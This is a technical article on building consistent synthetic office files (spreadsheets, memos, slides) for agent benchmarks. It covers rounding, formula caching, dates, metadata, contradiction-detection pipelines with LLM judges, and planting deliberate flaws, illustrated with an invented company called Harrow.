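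Builders also need to save the output of the other systems, because a second run can differ from the first. Even if a builder keeps SynthCorp's programs and calendar, a model writes documents and designs tables while the programs run. MiniCorp measures time by completed work instead of a real clock, so a slow model response can't change the order of messages, but its agents can still make different decisions when a saved state is replayed.

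The systems also differ in how much a builder has to write by hand:

| System | Written by hand | Supplied by language models |
|---|---|---|
| OrgForge | rules for outages, customers, staff and invoices; the validator | daily plans, some decisions, all prose |
| SynthCorp | the twelve operations, the checks, the scheduler and a library of complications | event types, their programs, proposed dates, documents |
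| MiniCorp | the market, competitors' behaviour and the list of permitted actions | employees' decisions and messages |

*SynthCorp* criticises the other two for relying on simulators that someone has to code for each kind of business. Flynt's own list of future work largely supports this criticism. OrgForge can change a company's name, industry and staff through a settings file. But it gives each customer only one contact and treats every incident as a failure of computer systems, so simulating Harrow's late shipment would require new code.

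In SynthCorp, the builder could describe the late shipment in a sentence or two and let the model design the event. Someone would still have to check that the event delays the right order, updates the order table and produces the support ticket.

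## Getting figures, dates and references right in spreadsheets, memos and decks

A figure can end up wrong in a file even if the fact record is right. Harrow's record lists net sales of $101,184, which has to appear in thousands on the board slide, as a formula in the workbook, and in a sentence in the memo.

### Calculate first, round last

Harrow's net sales grew from $93,600 in the second quarter to $101,184 in the third. If a program or a model works out growth from the rounded figures on a slide, the answer depends on the rounding:

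| Figures on the slide | Growth worked out from them |
|---|---|
| $101,184 and $93,600 | 8.1% |
| $101,000 and $94,000 | 7.4% |
| $0.10 million and $0.09 million | 11.1% |

To avoid this, the builder's code should calculate each derived fact once from unrounded values, store it at full precision (here 8.1026%), and then format a copy for each file. Derived values often end up in the answer key. In *Agent-R²* (2026), which generates office tasks for training agents, 19.1% of the specific numbers in the rubrics appear in neither the instruction nor the attached files, so an agent has to compute them.

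The slide will now show $101,000, $94,000 and 8.1%, but an agent that recalculates the growth rate from the two sales figures will get 7.4%. The slide is still correct. Sales that round to those two figures could have grown by anything from 6.3% to 8.6%. A footnote saying that growth was calculated from unrounded figures would explain the difference. Without one, an agent that questions the growth rate is being careful, and the grader shouldn't mark the agent down for it.

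A simple rule determines whether a rounded figure agrees with its source. Let *x* be the exact value, *d* the figure in the file and *u* the rounding step, such as $1,000 or 0.1 percentage points. The two agree if

|*d* − *x*| ≤ *u* ÷ 2

The slide's figure of $101,000 is $184 from the exact value, well within the $500 the rule allows. A growth figure of 7.4% fails because it is off by 0.7 percentage points and the rule allows only 0.05. The gross figure of $105,400 also fails, though it would pass as net sales under Flynt's 15% tolerance.

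The builder has to store the rounding step, because the digits alone may not reveal it. "$100,000" agrees with $101,184 if the writer rounded to the nearest ten thousand, but not if the writer rounded to the nearest thousand. Words like "nearly" and "over" also indicate whether the actual figure is below or above the rounded one. "Over $101,000" is true of Harrow's sales and "nearly $101,000" is false, even though the number is rounded correctly in both. Tools can also round exact halves differently. Excel's ROUND function turns 2.5 into 3, while Python's built-in function turns it into 2.

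Rounded figures may not add up to the rounded total. Suppose Harrow's net sales were $32,640 in July, $32,640 in August and $35,904 in September. A slide in thousands of dollars would show 33, 33 and 36, which add up to 102, but give the total as 101. Real companies print a note explaining such differences, and an invented company can do the same.

Working backwards from a total can cause a similar problem, because the rounded lines may not add up to it. A $10,000 quote split evenly over three deliveries gives three lines of $3,333.33, which is a cent short, so one line has to be $3,333.34. Gruenbaum and colleagues' generator produces pricing worksheets whose lines add up to the deal amount in the sales system. It also uses that deal for the commercial values in a renewal proposal for the same customer.

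Sometimes the company rounds partway through a calculation. If Harrow gave 4.5% off, each pump would cost $81.175. A firm that invoices pumps one at a time has to charge $81.18, so 1,240 invoices come to $100,663.20, which is $6.20 more than the unrounded total. The rounded price is then the true one, because customers paid it, so the record should round at the same point as the invoice.

### Slots for facts in prose

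A model can write Harrow's memo without typing any of its figures. The builder gives the model a list of slot names and descriptions, and the model writes "Net sales reached [Q3 net sales], up [Q3 growth] on the second quarter." Code checks that every slot exists in the record and that the model typed no digits outside the slots, then fills the slots in the memo's format.

The words around a number can still be wrong. If the builder changes the discount to 5%, growth falls to 7.0%, and the memo describes "an 7.0% rise". If second-quarter sales were $110,000, the memo would report a rise of −8.0%. The article and the word "rise" depend on the value, so they need their own slots, or the model has to rewrite the sentence when the value changes sign. An incorrect phrase like "a strong quarter" is harder to catch because it contains no number to compare with the record.

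Names, dates and methods also belong in slots. In the simulated month of Margaret Forsythe, the financial advisor from *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation*, three files gave different versions of one formula for weighing the tax cost of a sale. The memo multiplied the percentage gain by a factor for the holding period, the PDF divided the purchase cost by the market value, and the workbook used a third method, which was correct.

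*Omni-IO Skills* (2026) gives agents a similar rule for packages that mix media, such as a social media caption and a promotional video. A shared brief lists locked facts, names and dates that must appear unchanged in every item, while style and length can vary. This protects the facts only if the model follows the rule, whereas with slots, code copies them in.

The build should stop if any document still has an empty slot. One of Forsythe's documents still contained a bracketed note that an annual fee was "to be confirmed", although the compliance officer had already sent the exact wording. Such notes are at least easy to search for. Based on its simulations, Microsoft's team recommends using visible markers while drafting, because it considers a plausible wrong number more dangerous than a gap.

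### Formulas and their stored results

A spreadsheet cell can contain a typed number or a formula. If Harrow's growth cell contains the formula =B7/B8−1, with net sales in B7 and the previous quarter's in B8, it updates when someone edits the discount, while a pasted 8.1% stays the same. Tasks often depend on which of the two a cell contains. In the machine-guard task that Zhu and colleagues generated, the request includes an instruction to use formulas for calculated values "rather than typing results", and the rubric includes points for doing so.

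Excel files normally store a formula together with its most recent result. The libraries builders use to write workbooks generally cannot calculate that result. According to *Working with Formulas*, in the documentation for the Python library XlsxWriter, the library stores 0 instead and sets a flag for the spreadsheet program to recalculate when it opens the file. Excel does so, but viewers, PDF converters and some mobile apps may display the 0. Another Python library, openpyxl, never evaluates formulas, according to *Simple Formualae* in its documentation.

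Agents often open workbooks with these same libraries. According to openpyxl's *Simple usage*, a program can read either the formula or the value stored "the last time Excel read the sheet". If Excel has never read the sheet, the agent may see something quite different from what a person sees:

| Contents of Harrow's growth cell | Person using Excel | Program reading stored results |
|---|---|---|
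| Formula with 0 stored | 8.1% | 0 |
| Formula with no result stored | 8.1% | nothing |
| Formula after recalculation and saving | 8.1% | 0.0810 |
| Pasted value | 8.1% | 0.081 |

An agent that reports zero growth from the first kind of file has read it correctly, but the builder would probably record this as the agent's failure, particularly if the workbook looked correct in Excel.

XlsxWriter lets the builder supply a result along with the formula, so the cell displays that result before anyone recalculates the file. But the supplied result may not match the formula. If the builder supplies 8.1% and the formula points to gross sales by mistake, the file shows 8.1% until someone recalculates it, and 12.6% afterwards. *Add formulas to a workbook*, from the similar R package openxlsx2, warns that a stored result cannot be trusted until spreadsheet software has evaluated the formula.

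It is safer to open the finished workbook in a real spreadsheet program, recalculate, save, and compare every result with the record. The comparison also tests the formulas, because the workbook calculates its results independently of the record's code.

### Errors in workbooks and slides that models make

Several papers from 2026 test agents that build workbooks on their own. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 agents on valuing companies. For each company, the agent had to produce an eleven-sheet workbook, a memo and a file of sourced assumptions. Code checked for eight structural faults, including balance sheets that do not balance, business segments that do not add up to the total, and forecasts typed in as numbers instead of formulas.

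| Who built the workbook | Completed workbooks with at least one structural fault |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (best agent) | 10% |
| Senior analysts | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 46% |
| Junior analysts | 55% |
| Finance students | 74% |
| Kimi k2.6, Qwen3 Coder and Qwen3 235B (the most faults of any agents) | 88% each |

The best agent beat the senior analysts here, but every analyst scored higher overall because of their financial judgement. Lu and colleagues suggest that software is better than people at following a fixed format. Still, a builder who used that agent for 100 workbooks should expect about ten with a fault. One workbook in the study passed 96% of the individual checks, yet its balance sheet did not balance in any of the five forecast years.

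*MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) set agents 101 workbook-building tasks, and the best agent passed 16%. To pass, an agent had to get every answer right and meet almost all of up to about 125 other criteria, many about layout and clarity. That standard is strict, but accuracy was also below 60% on tasks of medium difficulty or harder. Most of the numerical errors came from misreading instructions or from poor judgement. In one case, an agent compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget that left it out.

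The individual failures are instructive for anyone generating files:

- **Numbers buried in formulas.** In *MBABench* (2026), an agent typed the ratio 0.26 into a formula when it should have pointed to the table of assumptions. Changing the table would then change nothing.
- **Formulas that point to the wrong place.** *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) describes an agent that wrote sensible formulas from general financial knowledge without checking which rows held which items. About 4% of its cells were right.
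- **Values where formulas belong.** In *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026), one column contained correct but typed numbers. The formula it needed was in the next column, shifted by one place, where it calculated nothing useful.
- **Corrections that stop at the notes.** *DeliverBench* (2026) reports a revised workbook whose change note gave the correct amount, while the old figure of 4,841.5 still fed the calculation.
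- **Miscounted items on slides.** In *PresentBench* (2026), a generated slide announced an evaluation of 21 models, when the source table listed 19.

These agents had to design a workbook and make financial decisions, which is harder than laying out known facts, so the error rate for a file like Harrow's is probably lower. A builder can avoid most of these failures by having code write the cells. If a template always puts net sales in B7, the growth formula can refer to B7 for every generated company.

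### Charts

A chart in a workbook plots a range of cells, so it matches the table as long as that range is correct. If Harrow adds a row for the fourth quarter but the chart's range still ends at the third, the chart will omit the new quarter.

Slides are harder to keep consistent because a PowerPoint chart usually carries its own small embedded workbook and a stored copy of the numbers, and correcting the main sales workbook changes neither. The builder's code should regenerate the chart from the record whenever a value changes. A chart pasted as a picture has no data behind it, so an agent can only estimate the values from the image.

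*PresentBench* requires every point in a line, scatter or radar chart to match the source exactly, because a chart can show the right trend with the wrong values. Even an accurate chart can mislead. If the axis of Harrow's bar chart starts at $90,000, the third-quarter bar is about three times as tall as the second-quarter bar, although growth was only 8.1%. A builder may want this to test whether agents notice misleading charts, but should choose it deliberately rather than leave the axis to the software's default settings.

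### Units, currencies and periods

Each number in the record needs a unit, a currency, a definition and a period. According to advice drawn from the Microsoft simulations, analysts should keep a register of every shared figure, with its exact value, source, currency and time scope. They should also not treat quarterly and annual figures for the same measure as interchangeable, even when they are close in size.

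Excel can display 101,184 as 101 under the heading "$ thousands" while the cell keeps the full number. This is a convenient way to leave rounding until last, but an agent that reads the cell through a library gets 101,184 under the same heading and may report sales of $101 million. The builder can avoid this by storing 101.184 under that heading, or by leaving out the heading and showing whole dollars.

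A currency conversion is a derived fact that depends on which rate the company used. Suppose the average rate for the quarter was €0.90 to the dollar and the rate on 30 September was €0.92. Harrow's net sales would be €91,066 at the first rate and €93,089 at the second, and either figure could be defensible. The record has to contain the rate and its date, and the files should state both. If the currencies are real, an agent may also look up the actual rate and find that the invented one is wrong.

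It is safest to store a quarter as its start and end dates. Harrow's third quarter runs from 1 July to 30 September, but those months are the second quarter at a company whose financial year starts in April. If the record stores the dates, code can produce the right label for each company.

Months differ in length, which matters when files contain daily, monthly and yearly totals. In an example from Poeltl and colleagues, a cost of $100 a day comes to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February. An agent that divides the annual $36,500 by twelve gets $3,041.67 for both. Their task requires a company model that covers 3,653 days and derives every monthly and yearly figure from the daily ones. A generator should also create the smallest units first and add them up.

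### Dates that depend on the file's own date

Harrow's order HP-2071 was due to ship on Wednesday 12 August 2026 and left on Wednesday 19 August. In an email dated Friday 21 August, "last Wednesday" could mean either day, so the reader can't tell whether the order left on time, even though the answer key has only one answer.

Code can produce such phrases from the event's date and the file's date. For an event on 19 August, it writes "yesterday" in an email dated 20 August, "on Wednesday" in a file dated 21 August, and "on 19 August" in the October memo. If either date changes, the next run updates the phrase. When a file quotes an earlier message, the code has to use the original message's date instead. If someone forwards the 20 August email a week later, "yesterday" in the quoted text still refers to 19 August.

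Numeric dates are also ambiguous between countries. An American reads 10/9/2026 as 9 October, the date of Harrow's memo, but a British reader takes it as 10 September, before the quarter had ended. Each company should use one date format, and prose can spell out the month.

Dates in a workbook should be stored as date values so that formulas can sort and subtract them. Excel stores a date as a count of days, so 9 October 2026 is 46304, and the reader sees that number if the code writes it without a date format. Text that looks like a date is readable, but a formula may not recognise it.

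Functions that return the current date can change the results of any test that lasts longer than a day. If Harrow's workbook uses TODAY() to calculate how long an invoice has been overdue, an agent running in December gets a different answer from one that ran in October. The workbook should calculate from a fixed date in a labelled cell. A similar criterion from Poeltl and colleagues requires a single anchor date to drive every period in a model, so that an analyst can move the whole timeline by changing one cell.

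### File names, versions and links

If Harrow's memo refers to "Q3_Sales_v2.xlsx", a file with exactly that name has to exist in a folder the agent can open, and it has to contain version 2. The simplest method is to use a placeholder for each file name and fill it in from the list of planned files. References to a slide number or a table need to be filled in after the layout is final, because adding one slide at the front turns slide 4 into slide 5.

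A generator needs a rule for what changes between versions of a file. The advice from the Microsoft simulations is to put the version number in both the file name and the header, and never to reuse a number once a file has gone out, so a mistake in version 1.1 is corrected in version 1.2. The generator's record should therefore hold the facts as they stood for each version. If version 1 of Harrow's workbook used a 5% discount, the early draft of the memo should use 5% too.

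Files that track the state of a project can be out of date as well. In another case from *DeliverBench*, a closing memo recorded that some calibration data had arrived, while the task register still listed the data as missing. A generator can fill in the status in both files from one field, unless the builder wants the register to be out of date.

Links often break when files move from the machine that made them to the agent's environment. A link to a folder on the builder's computer will fail in the new environment and reveal where the file came from. Relative links, which give the route from one file to another, still work after the move if the folders keep their arrangement. The builder should test the links in a copy of the agent's environment.

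### Authors and timestamps

Word, Excel and PowerPoint files store metadata, including the author, the last editor, the dates of creation and last change, and the program that saved the file. A library that generates these files may enter its own name as the author and the time of generation as the creation date. Harrow's October memo would then list the library as its author and have a creation date in December, within a second of the workbook's and the deck's.

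The builder can set each file's author and date fields from the record. The memo's author should be someone who worked at Harrow on 9 October, and the workbook should have been saved before the deck that quotes it. The dates that the operating system shows should also match the record, and copying the files may reset them. Agents may legitimately check this information, for example to find the latest of three similar drafts.

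Gruenbaum and colleagues take each document's author from the generated company's staff. They also fix the archive metadata and timestamps so that the same settings always produce the same bytes, which lets one file appear unchanged in Google Drive, Dropbox and SharePoint. A fixed timestamp may still be implausible. Some tools, for example, date every entry in an archive 1 January 1980, the earliest date the zip format allows. Taking the times from the record makes them both repeatable and plausible.

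Metadata in real files can identify people. Before releasing professional analysts' workbooks, Lu and colleagues removed author details, file paths and link targets, and confirmed that the number of formulas had not changed. A second, independent scan found nothing left to remove. Builders who mix real documents with invented ones may need to do the same, and would then have to decide what to put in the empty fields.

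### Producing the files and opening them again

The last step turns the content into Office files and PDFs. Gruenbaum and colleagues use a renderer, a program that keeps tables as tables in spreadsheets and headings as headings in Word. The Microsoft team's agent makes its own files using skills, which are packages of instructions and tools for a particular kind of work. It used open-source skills from the company MiniMax for Office files and PDFs, and Anthropic's for other types. These skills help an agent produce a working slide deck, but they do not determine what its numbers should be. Forsythe's files were well formed but still inconsistent with one another.

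Zhu and colleagues have their model generate companion files with code, then reopen each one to check it. The model must confirm that names, totals and dates agree, that nothing is empty or cut short, that references to other files resolve, and that no placeholder text remains. Totals may differ only if the difference is intentional and documented. The model records each file's results and a hash of its contents in a manifest.

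Reopening the files catches any that are damaged or unfinished. A model that reopens Harrow's workbook with openpyxl can confirm that the growth formula is present, but it needs to recalculate the workbook first to see the formula's result. Exporting the deck and the memo to PDF and looking at the pages catches further problems, such as text that runs off a slide or a column too narrow to show its numbers.

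The manifest is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the model that made the files also fills it in. Code could independently check most of its items, including whether each file opens and each link resolves. *Agent-R²* reports a manual audit of 100 generated tasks, in which 95% had attachments with compatible entities, dates and assumptions. One failure combined specifications for graphics processors with data on specialised Bitcoin-mining chips. Checking that files open and formulas work could miss this kind of error.

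## Checking that the finished files agree

Files that open and recalculate properly can still contradict one another, so the builder also has to compare their contents. Some comparisons have a definite answer, while others depend on a model's judgement. The builder should run the definite ones first because they take little compute and leave fewer errors for the less reliable checks to find.

### Checks that need only code

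| Check | Example from Harrow's files |
|---|---|
| Identifiers resolve | Every customer number in the order table exists in the customer table, and the order table includes HP-2071. |
| Totals add up | The orders sum to $105,400, and subtracting the discount leaves $101,184. |
| Events follow their causes | The customer complains after the missed shipping date, not before. |
| Named files exist | The folder contains the workbook that the memo cites, in the right version. |
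| Figures match the record | The slide's $101,000 is within half a rounding step of the stored value. |

The checking code should recompute totals from the finished order table. If it only compares a slide's figure with the record it came from, it will find nothing wrong even if half the orders are missing from the table. It should also check each file against the facts as they stood on that file's date.

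### Turning sentences into claims

Prose takes more work to check. Suppose the memo includes the sentence "Fenwick's pumps finally left on the 19th, a week late, because the gaskets never arrived." It contains three claims: the order shipped on 19 August, it was seven days late, and missing gaskets caused the delay. To compare each claim with the record, the checker needs its subject, property, value, unit and period.

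Code can recognise identifiers, amounts and most dates by their form, but a model has to work out that "Fenwick's pumps" means order HP-2071. If the builder wrote the memo with slots for its figures, code can look up which fact each figure came from. Sutradhar and colleagues' pipeline also makes matching easier by storing a pointer from each email to the diary entry it was based on.

Extraction introduces its own errors, and a misread claim can look just like a contradiction. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to split Wikipedia passages into single facts, then an automatic filter to select 1,880 that seemed to conflict with other articles. Annotators compared these with their source paragraphs and kept only 955. The filter favoured misread facts, so it probably made extraction look worse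 than it was, but a contradiction checker favours misread facts in the same way. The checker should therefore keep the original sentence with every claim.

### The checking procedure

The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Run the code checks on all the files, and fix any failures before continuing.
2. Split the prose of each file into claims.
3. For each claim, look up the matching fact as it stood on the file's date.
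4. If the claim is a name, number or date, have code compare it with the fact, allowing for rounding.
5. Otherwise, give a model the passage, the text around it and the stored fact, and ask whether the passage supports the fact, contradicts it or does neither.
6. If the record has no matching fact, put the claim on a list of unrecorded claims. Group the list by subject and compare the claims in each group with one another.
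7. Report every contradiction that is not a planned flaw, with both passages side by side.

The model in step 5 can be an LLM judge or an entailment model, such as the small one Flynt used to check whether OrgForge's text supported the facts.

Harrow's record has no field for the cause of the late shipment, so the claim about gaskets goes on the list of unrecorded claims. If a support ticket gives the delivery firm as the cause, that claim goes in the same group, and comparing the two claims reveals the conflict. The builder can then delete one claim, or add the true cause to the record and check every file against it.

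### Why the record saves so much work

If every file agrees with the record about the discount, the files also agree with each other about it. Checking *n* files against the record takes *n* comparisons, while checking every pair of files takes *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2:

| Files | Each file with the record | Every pair of files |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 499,500 |
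| 512,000 (the size of EnterpriseRAG-Bench) | 512,000 | about 131 billion |

Doubling the number of files doubles the work in the middle column and roughly quadruples it in the last.

Comparing claims in pairs can also miss contradictions. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a set of claims can be inconsistent even when every pair in it is compatible. Suppose Harrow's price list gives $85 per pump, the workbook gives 1,240 pumps, and the deck gives gross sales of $104,500. Any two of these could be true together, but not all three. If a record contains the correct gross sales of $105,400, comparing the deck with that record is enough to expose the error.

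Without a record, the builder has to narrow down the pairs. A system that As Sami, Tang and colleagues describe in *CLASH* (2026) does this for workplace policies. One of its tests used 100 policy documents from a local government, with 1,755 clauses and therefore about 1.54 million pairs. The researchers had inserted 100 contradictions. The system worked in four stages:

- A model added a sentence to each clause, explaining its purpose and whom it covers.
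- For each clause, a model also wrote an imaginary clause that would contradict it. A search program then found the 25 real clauses most similar to the original and the imaginary one combined, which left about 31,000 pairs.
- A small, fast model kept any pair that might conflict, which left 490.
- A stronger model judged each remaining pair, with five clauses of context on either side of each clause.

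By the end of the third stage, eight of the inserted contradictions had already dropped out, and no later check could recover them.

### SynthCorp's audit

Google's team audited the files of all seven companies it had simulated with SynthCorp, looking for 14 types of error. Code checked for nine, including broken links between tables, failed database operations and events missing from the calendar. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the other five, which require understanding what each event was supposed to do.

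In the first pass, the judge proposed defects and quoted the evidence and the requirement for each. In the second, it checked that the quotations were genuine and that the requirement did call for the missing behaviour. It kept only defects that would change the answer to an analytical question or break a dependency named in the event's description.

The six smaller companies passed every code-based check. For the largest, a coffee chain, 33 of about 15,700 database operations failed, and 34 of about 1,000 tables were unexpectedly empty. One faulty daily operation accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. A faulty query could also leave a table empty, along with every table that drew on it.

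The five types that the judge assessed were more common:

| Error | Example | Six smaller companies | Largest company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken dependency between columns or rows | two related columns filled independently | 6.2% | about 17% |
| Operator contract violation | a report cites a column that does not exist | 3.6% | 7.1% |
| Missing random variation | the same number of customers every day | 1.4% | about 2% |
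| Missing output | a required table or document never appears | 0.9% | about 2% |
| Instructions not followed | restocking happens after the shop opens | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Across all seven companies, 12.7% of the required dependencies were broken. A contract violation occurs when an operator, which is one step of an event's program, reports success but produces something that contradicts its inputs. Most of these violations were documents whose figures, status codes or column descriptions disagreed with the data.

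The share of documents with such contradictions is probably well above 3.6%, because many operators never write a document. The audit also counts a faulty operator once, even if it produces a wrong report every day for a month. Nobody measured how many defects the judge missed.

The largest company's higher rates may not be due to size alone, because the team generated that company with Gemini 3.8 Flash and the other six with Gemini 4 Argon.

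Passing the code checks also didn't mean the numbers were right. The simulated bank passed all nine types of check, but in a separate test, balances failed to reconcile on about 8% of account-days. Its payroll event had calculated new balances from a table that lagged behind the transactions. At the simulated logistics firm, 450 invoices stored the 19% tax rate as 0.19 and 1,200 stored it as 19.0. The tax amounts were correct on all of them, so a check of the totals would pass, but an agent that multiplied by the stored rate could be wrong by a factor of 100.

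According to *SynthCorp*, errors like these do not affect the reference answers, because the team computes those answers from the finished database. But an agent that relies on a document with the wrong status code could still lose marks.

### How well models find contradictions

A contradiction detector's recall is the share of real contradictions it finds, and its precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Two groups besides As Sami and colleagues have measured both on documents. Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared passages from original and altered PDFs. *LegalWiz* (2025) used generated legal documents with inserted contradictions.

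| Test | Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local government policies (As Sami and colleagues) | GPT-5.1, after screening | 76% | 94% |
| University regulations (As Sami and colleagues) | GPT-5.1, after screening | 86% | 88% |
| Altered PDFs (Zahweh and colleagues) | GPT-4o mini | 79% | 95% |
| Real contradictions in Wikipedia (Zahweh and colleagues) | GPT-4o mini | 67% | not measured |
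| Contradictions within one legal document (*LegalWiz*) | entailment model | 82% | 37% |

*LegalWiz* got better results by having an LLM judge review what the entailment model flagged, which reduced the false alarms.

For the local government policies, the models that As Sami and colleagues tested found 82–94% of the contradictions within one document but only 55–59% of those between documents, a gap that is not visible in the average recall. Harrow's builder mostly needs to find contradictions between documents. The gap was smaller for the university's regulations, where the models found 85–89% within one document and 74–83% between documents.

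GPT-5.1 raised far fewer false alarms when it saw the surrounding clauses. With only the two clauses, it found 81 of the 100 contradictions and raised 29 false alarms. With the surrounding clauses, it found 76 and raised five. Policies often give a general rule and then an exception, so a clause read alone can seem to conflict with another when it doesn't. But judges with search tools to find more context did worse, partly because they found unrelated material that seemed to explain the conflict away.

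Asking a model to find all the contradictions in a whole document at once worked badly. Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick found over 90% of the contradictions this way, but fewer than 14% of their reports were correct.

These precision figures are somewhat inflated because Sami and colleagues did not count a false alarm if it involved one of the clauses they had inserted, reasoning that such pairs were a by-product of the test. Still, the system also found five contradictions that nobody had planted, three in the university's regulations and two in US Defense Department personnel policies. In one, the university required the same discrimination report on two different forms.

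Judges miss some errors that matter in financial files. Zahweh and colleagues found that their judge typically missed conflicts between passages that were identical except for one name or number. It detected the difference but classed it as immaterial. Such a judge could accept 1,420 pumps in one file and 1,240 in another, so code should compare the numbers. The judge's stated confidence didn't help either. On two sets of sentence pairs, its confidence was at least 0.85 for every conflict it reported, whether or not the report was correct.

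References are hard to check even when the cited file exists. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), models checked citations in legal texts and caught nearly all citations to the wrong case. In court opinions, they caught only 36.5–60.6% of citations that named the right case but the wrong page. They often missed these errors because they accepted a page on the same topic as sufficient support. If Harrow's memo cites the wrong sheet of the right workbook, a model judge could easily miss it.

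False alarms tend to come from legitimate differences. Semnani and colleagues list rounding, facts from different periods, and people or places that share a name. A record with units, dates and unique identifiers prevents most of these false alarms. Their detector had none of this information and flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts. People confirmed 23 of those as real contradictions.

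The wording of the question also affects the results. When *CASCADE* (2026) tested models on software and its documentation, asking "is there an inconsistency?" produced fewer false alarms than asking whether the two were consistent, but it missed more real errors. A builder could ask whether the files are consistent to collect candidate errors, then ask whether there is an inconsistency to confirm them.

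Even a precise detector can produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. In Zahweh and colleagues' test, about a third of the PDF pairs contained a real conflict, and their judge wrongly flagged nine (2.3%) of the 396 pairs that did not. At the same rates, a builder who ran it on 5,000 claims, 25 of them wrong, would find about 20 of the errors and get about 113 false alarms, so only about one report in seven would be real.

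GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from 2024, so current models would probably do better. None of these studies tested the mix of workbooks, memos and slides that an office file set contains.

### Judges that share the generator's blind spots

A judge is least useful where it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the files. If a model misread an ambiguous line in Harrow's brief, a second copy used as the judge may well misread it too and approve the memo.

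*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes when they share a developer or a base architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, so the overlap may grow as models improve. Having a different model do the second review reduces the overlap somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their findings, compared with 37–46% for reviews by different models.

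A second judge model could catch many of the first one's mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic grade agents' work, and the sets of items they graded wrongly overlapped by only 16.1% on average for research tasks and 20.6% for coding. However, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that mixing model families makes errors less correlated but doesn't remove the blind spot the models share, so some errors still get past both judges.

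Google's team sensibly generated its companies with Gemini and judged them with Claude. Using a fact record probably helps more, because the judge can then compare a passage with a stored fact instead of working out the right answer from the same ambiguous brief.

The builder can also estimate how many errors a judge misses by inserting known errors into a copy of the files. If the judge finds 40 of 50 inserted errors, its recall is about 80%. If it also found 20 real errors in the original files, those files probably contained about 25, so about five remain. This estimate may be too optimistic, since real errors can be harder to find than inserted ones. Zahweh and colleagues' judge caught 79% of the contradictions in the altered PDFs but only 67% of the real ones in Wikipedia.

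### Repairs that introduce new errors

Finding an error is easier than fixing it without causing another. On the debugging tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50% for individual edits but 12% for getting the whole workbook right.

Models may also delete too much. He et al. gave models sets of roughly 30 claims with a few contradictions and asked for the largest consistent subset. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept only 61.7% of the claims it should have kept. In their method, the model searches for the smallest group of claims that cannot all be true, removes one of them, and repeats until the set is consistent. With this method, the same model kept 95.7%. The advantage was smaller on an easier test, where Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better without the method.

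Neither method identifies which claim is true. If Harrow's price, quantity and gross sales conflict, deleting any one of them makes the other two consistent. A builder with a record of the true figures can see that the gross sales figure on the slide is wrong and replace it.

It is therefore best to correct the record, template or brief and regenerate the affected file. If a model edits a file directly, the builder should rerun every check, including those the old version passed, and restore the old version if the edit added an error, as SynthCorp's compiler does with its programs.

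Regenerating a memo until the judge approves it still lets some errors through. Suppose one draft in ten contains an error, and the judge catches 80% of these without raising false alarms. Of every 100 drafts, it approves the 90 good ones and two bad ones, so about 2% of approved memos still contain an error. More retries will not lower that figure, because the remaining errors are the ones the judge misses.

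## Planting flaws and checking that each task has one right answer

Harrow's set would be a poor test if every file in it were correct. Real workbooks contain duplicate orders, outdated prices and empty cells, and part of office work is noticing them. If the files had no errors, an agent that adds up a column without checking it would score as well as one that checks it first.

Suppose the builder enters order HP-2071, for 40 pumps, twice. An agent that adds up the order table gets gross sales of $108,800 and growth of 11.6%, while an agent that removes the duplicate gets the correct growth of 8.1%. The builder has to record the flaw, or the consistency checks will report it as an accident and someone may remove it. Worse, if code calculates the answer key from the order table, the key will be 11.6% and the agent that removed the duplicate will be marked wrong.

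An entry for this flaw could contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the file shows | two rows for HP-2071, 40 pumps each |
| What is true | Fenwick Irrigation placed one order for 40 pumps |
| Evidence the agent can find | both rows have the same number and dates, and the support ticket mentions one delivery |
| Effect on the answer | growth is 8.1%, not 11.6% |
| Expected response | leave out the duplicate and say so |

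It is easy to forget to include this evidence. If the two rows had different order numbers and no ticket mentioned the delivery, Fenwick could have placed two orders, and both growth figures would be defensible.

### Flaws to ignore and flaws to catch

Some planned flaws are only background and don't affect any task's answer. Gruenbaum and colleagues, who put flaws in 3% of their company records, have a second generator that builds databases for the company's own applications. After filling the tables, its code adds inconsistent capitalization, extra spaces and placeholder text. It doesn't change the columns that link tables or the columns that any answer depends on.

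This keeps the answer key correct without anyone having to work out what each flaw changed. The drawback is that an agent never has to clean these databases to get an answer right. A realistic trap would be to put "europe" instead of "Europe" in some rows, which an agent filtering for the exact word would miss. A builder who wants that trap can calculate the answer before adding the flaw. This works for inconsistent capitalization because the intended value is still clear. But placeholder text destroys the value, so the agent may have no way to recover the stored answer.

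Other flaws are there for the agent to catch. In *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation*, Margaret Forsythe's new client, Robert Castellano, has a file of year-end account statements. The summary row lists 18% of one account as international investments, but the individual holdings add up to 16.3%. The set-up notes describe this gap as one "that the agent must detect". Errors also come from Forsythe's junior associate, Kevin Tran, because the model playing him has instructions to confuse percentages with basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and to leave dates off the data.

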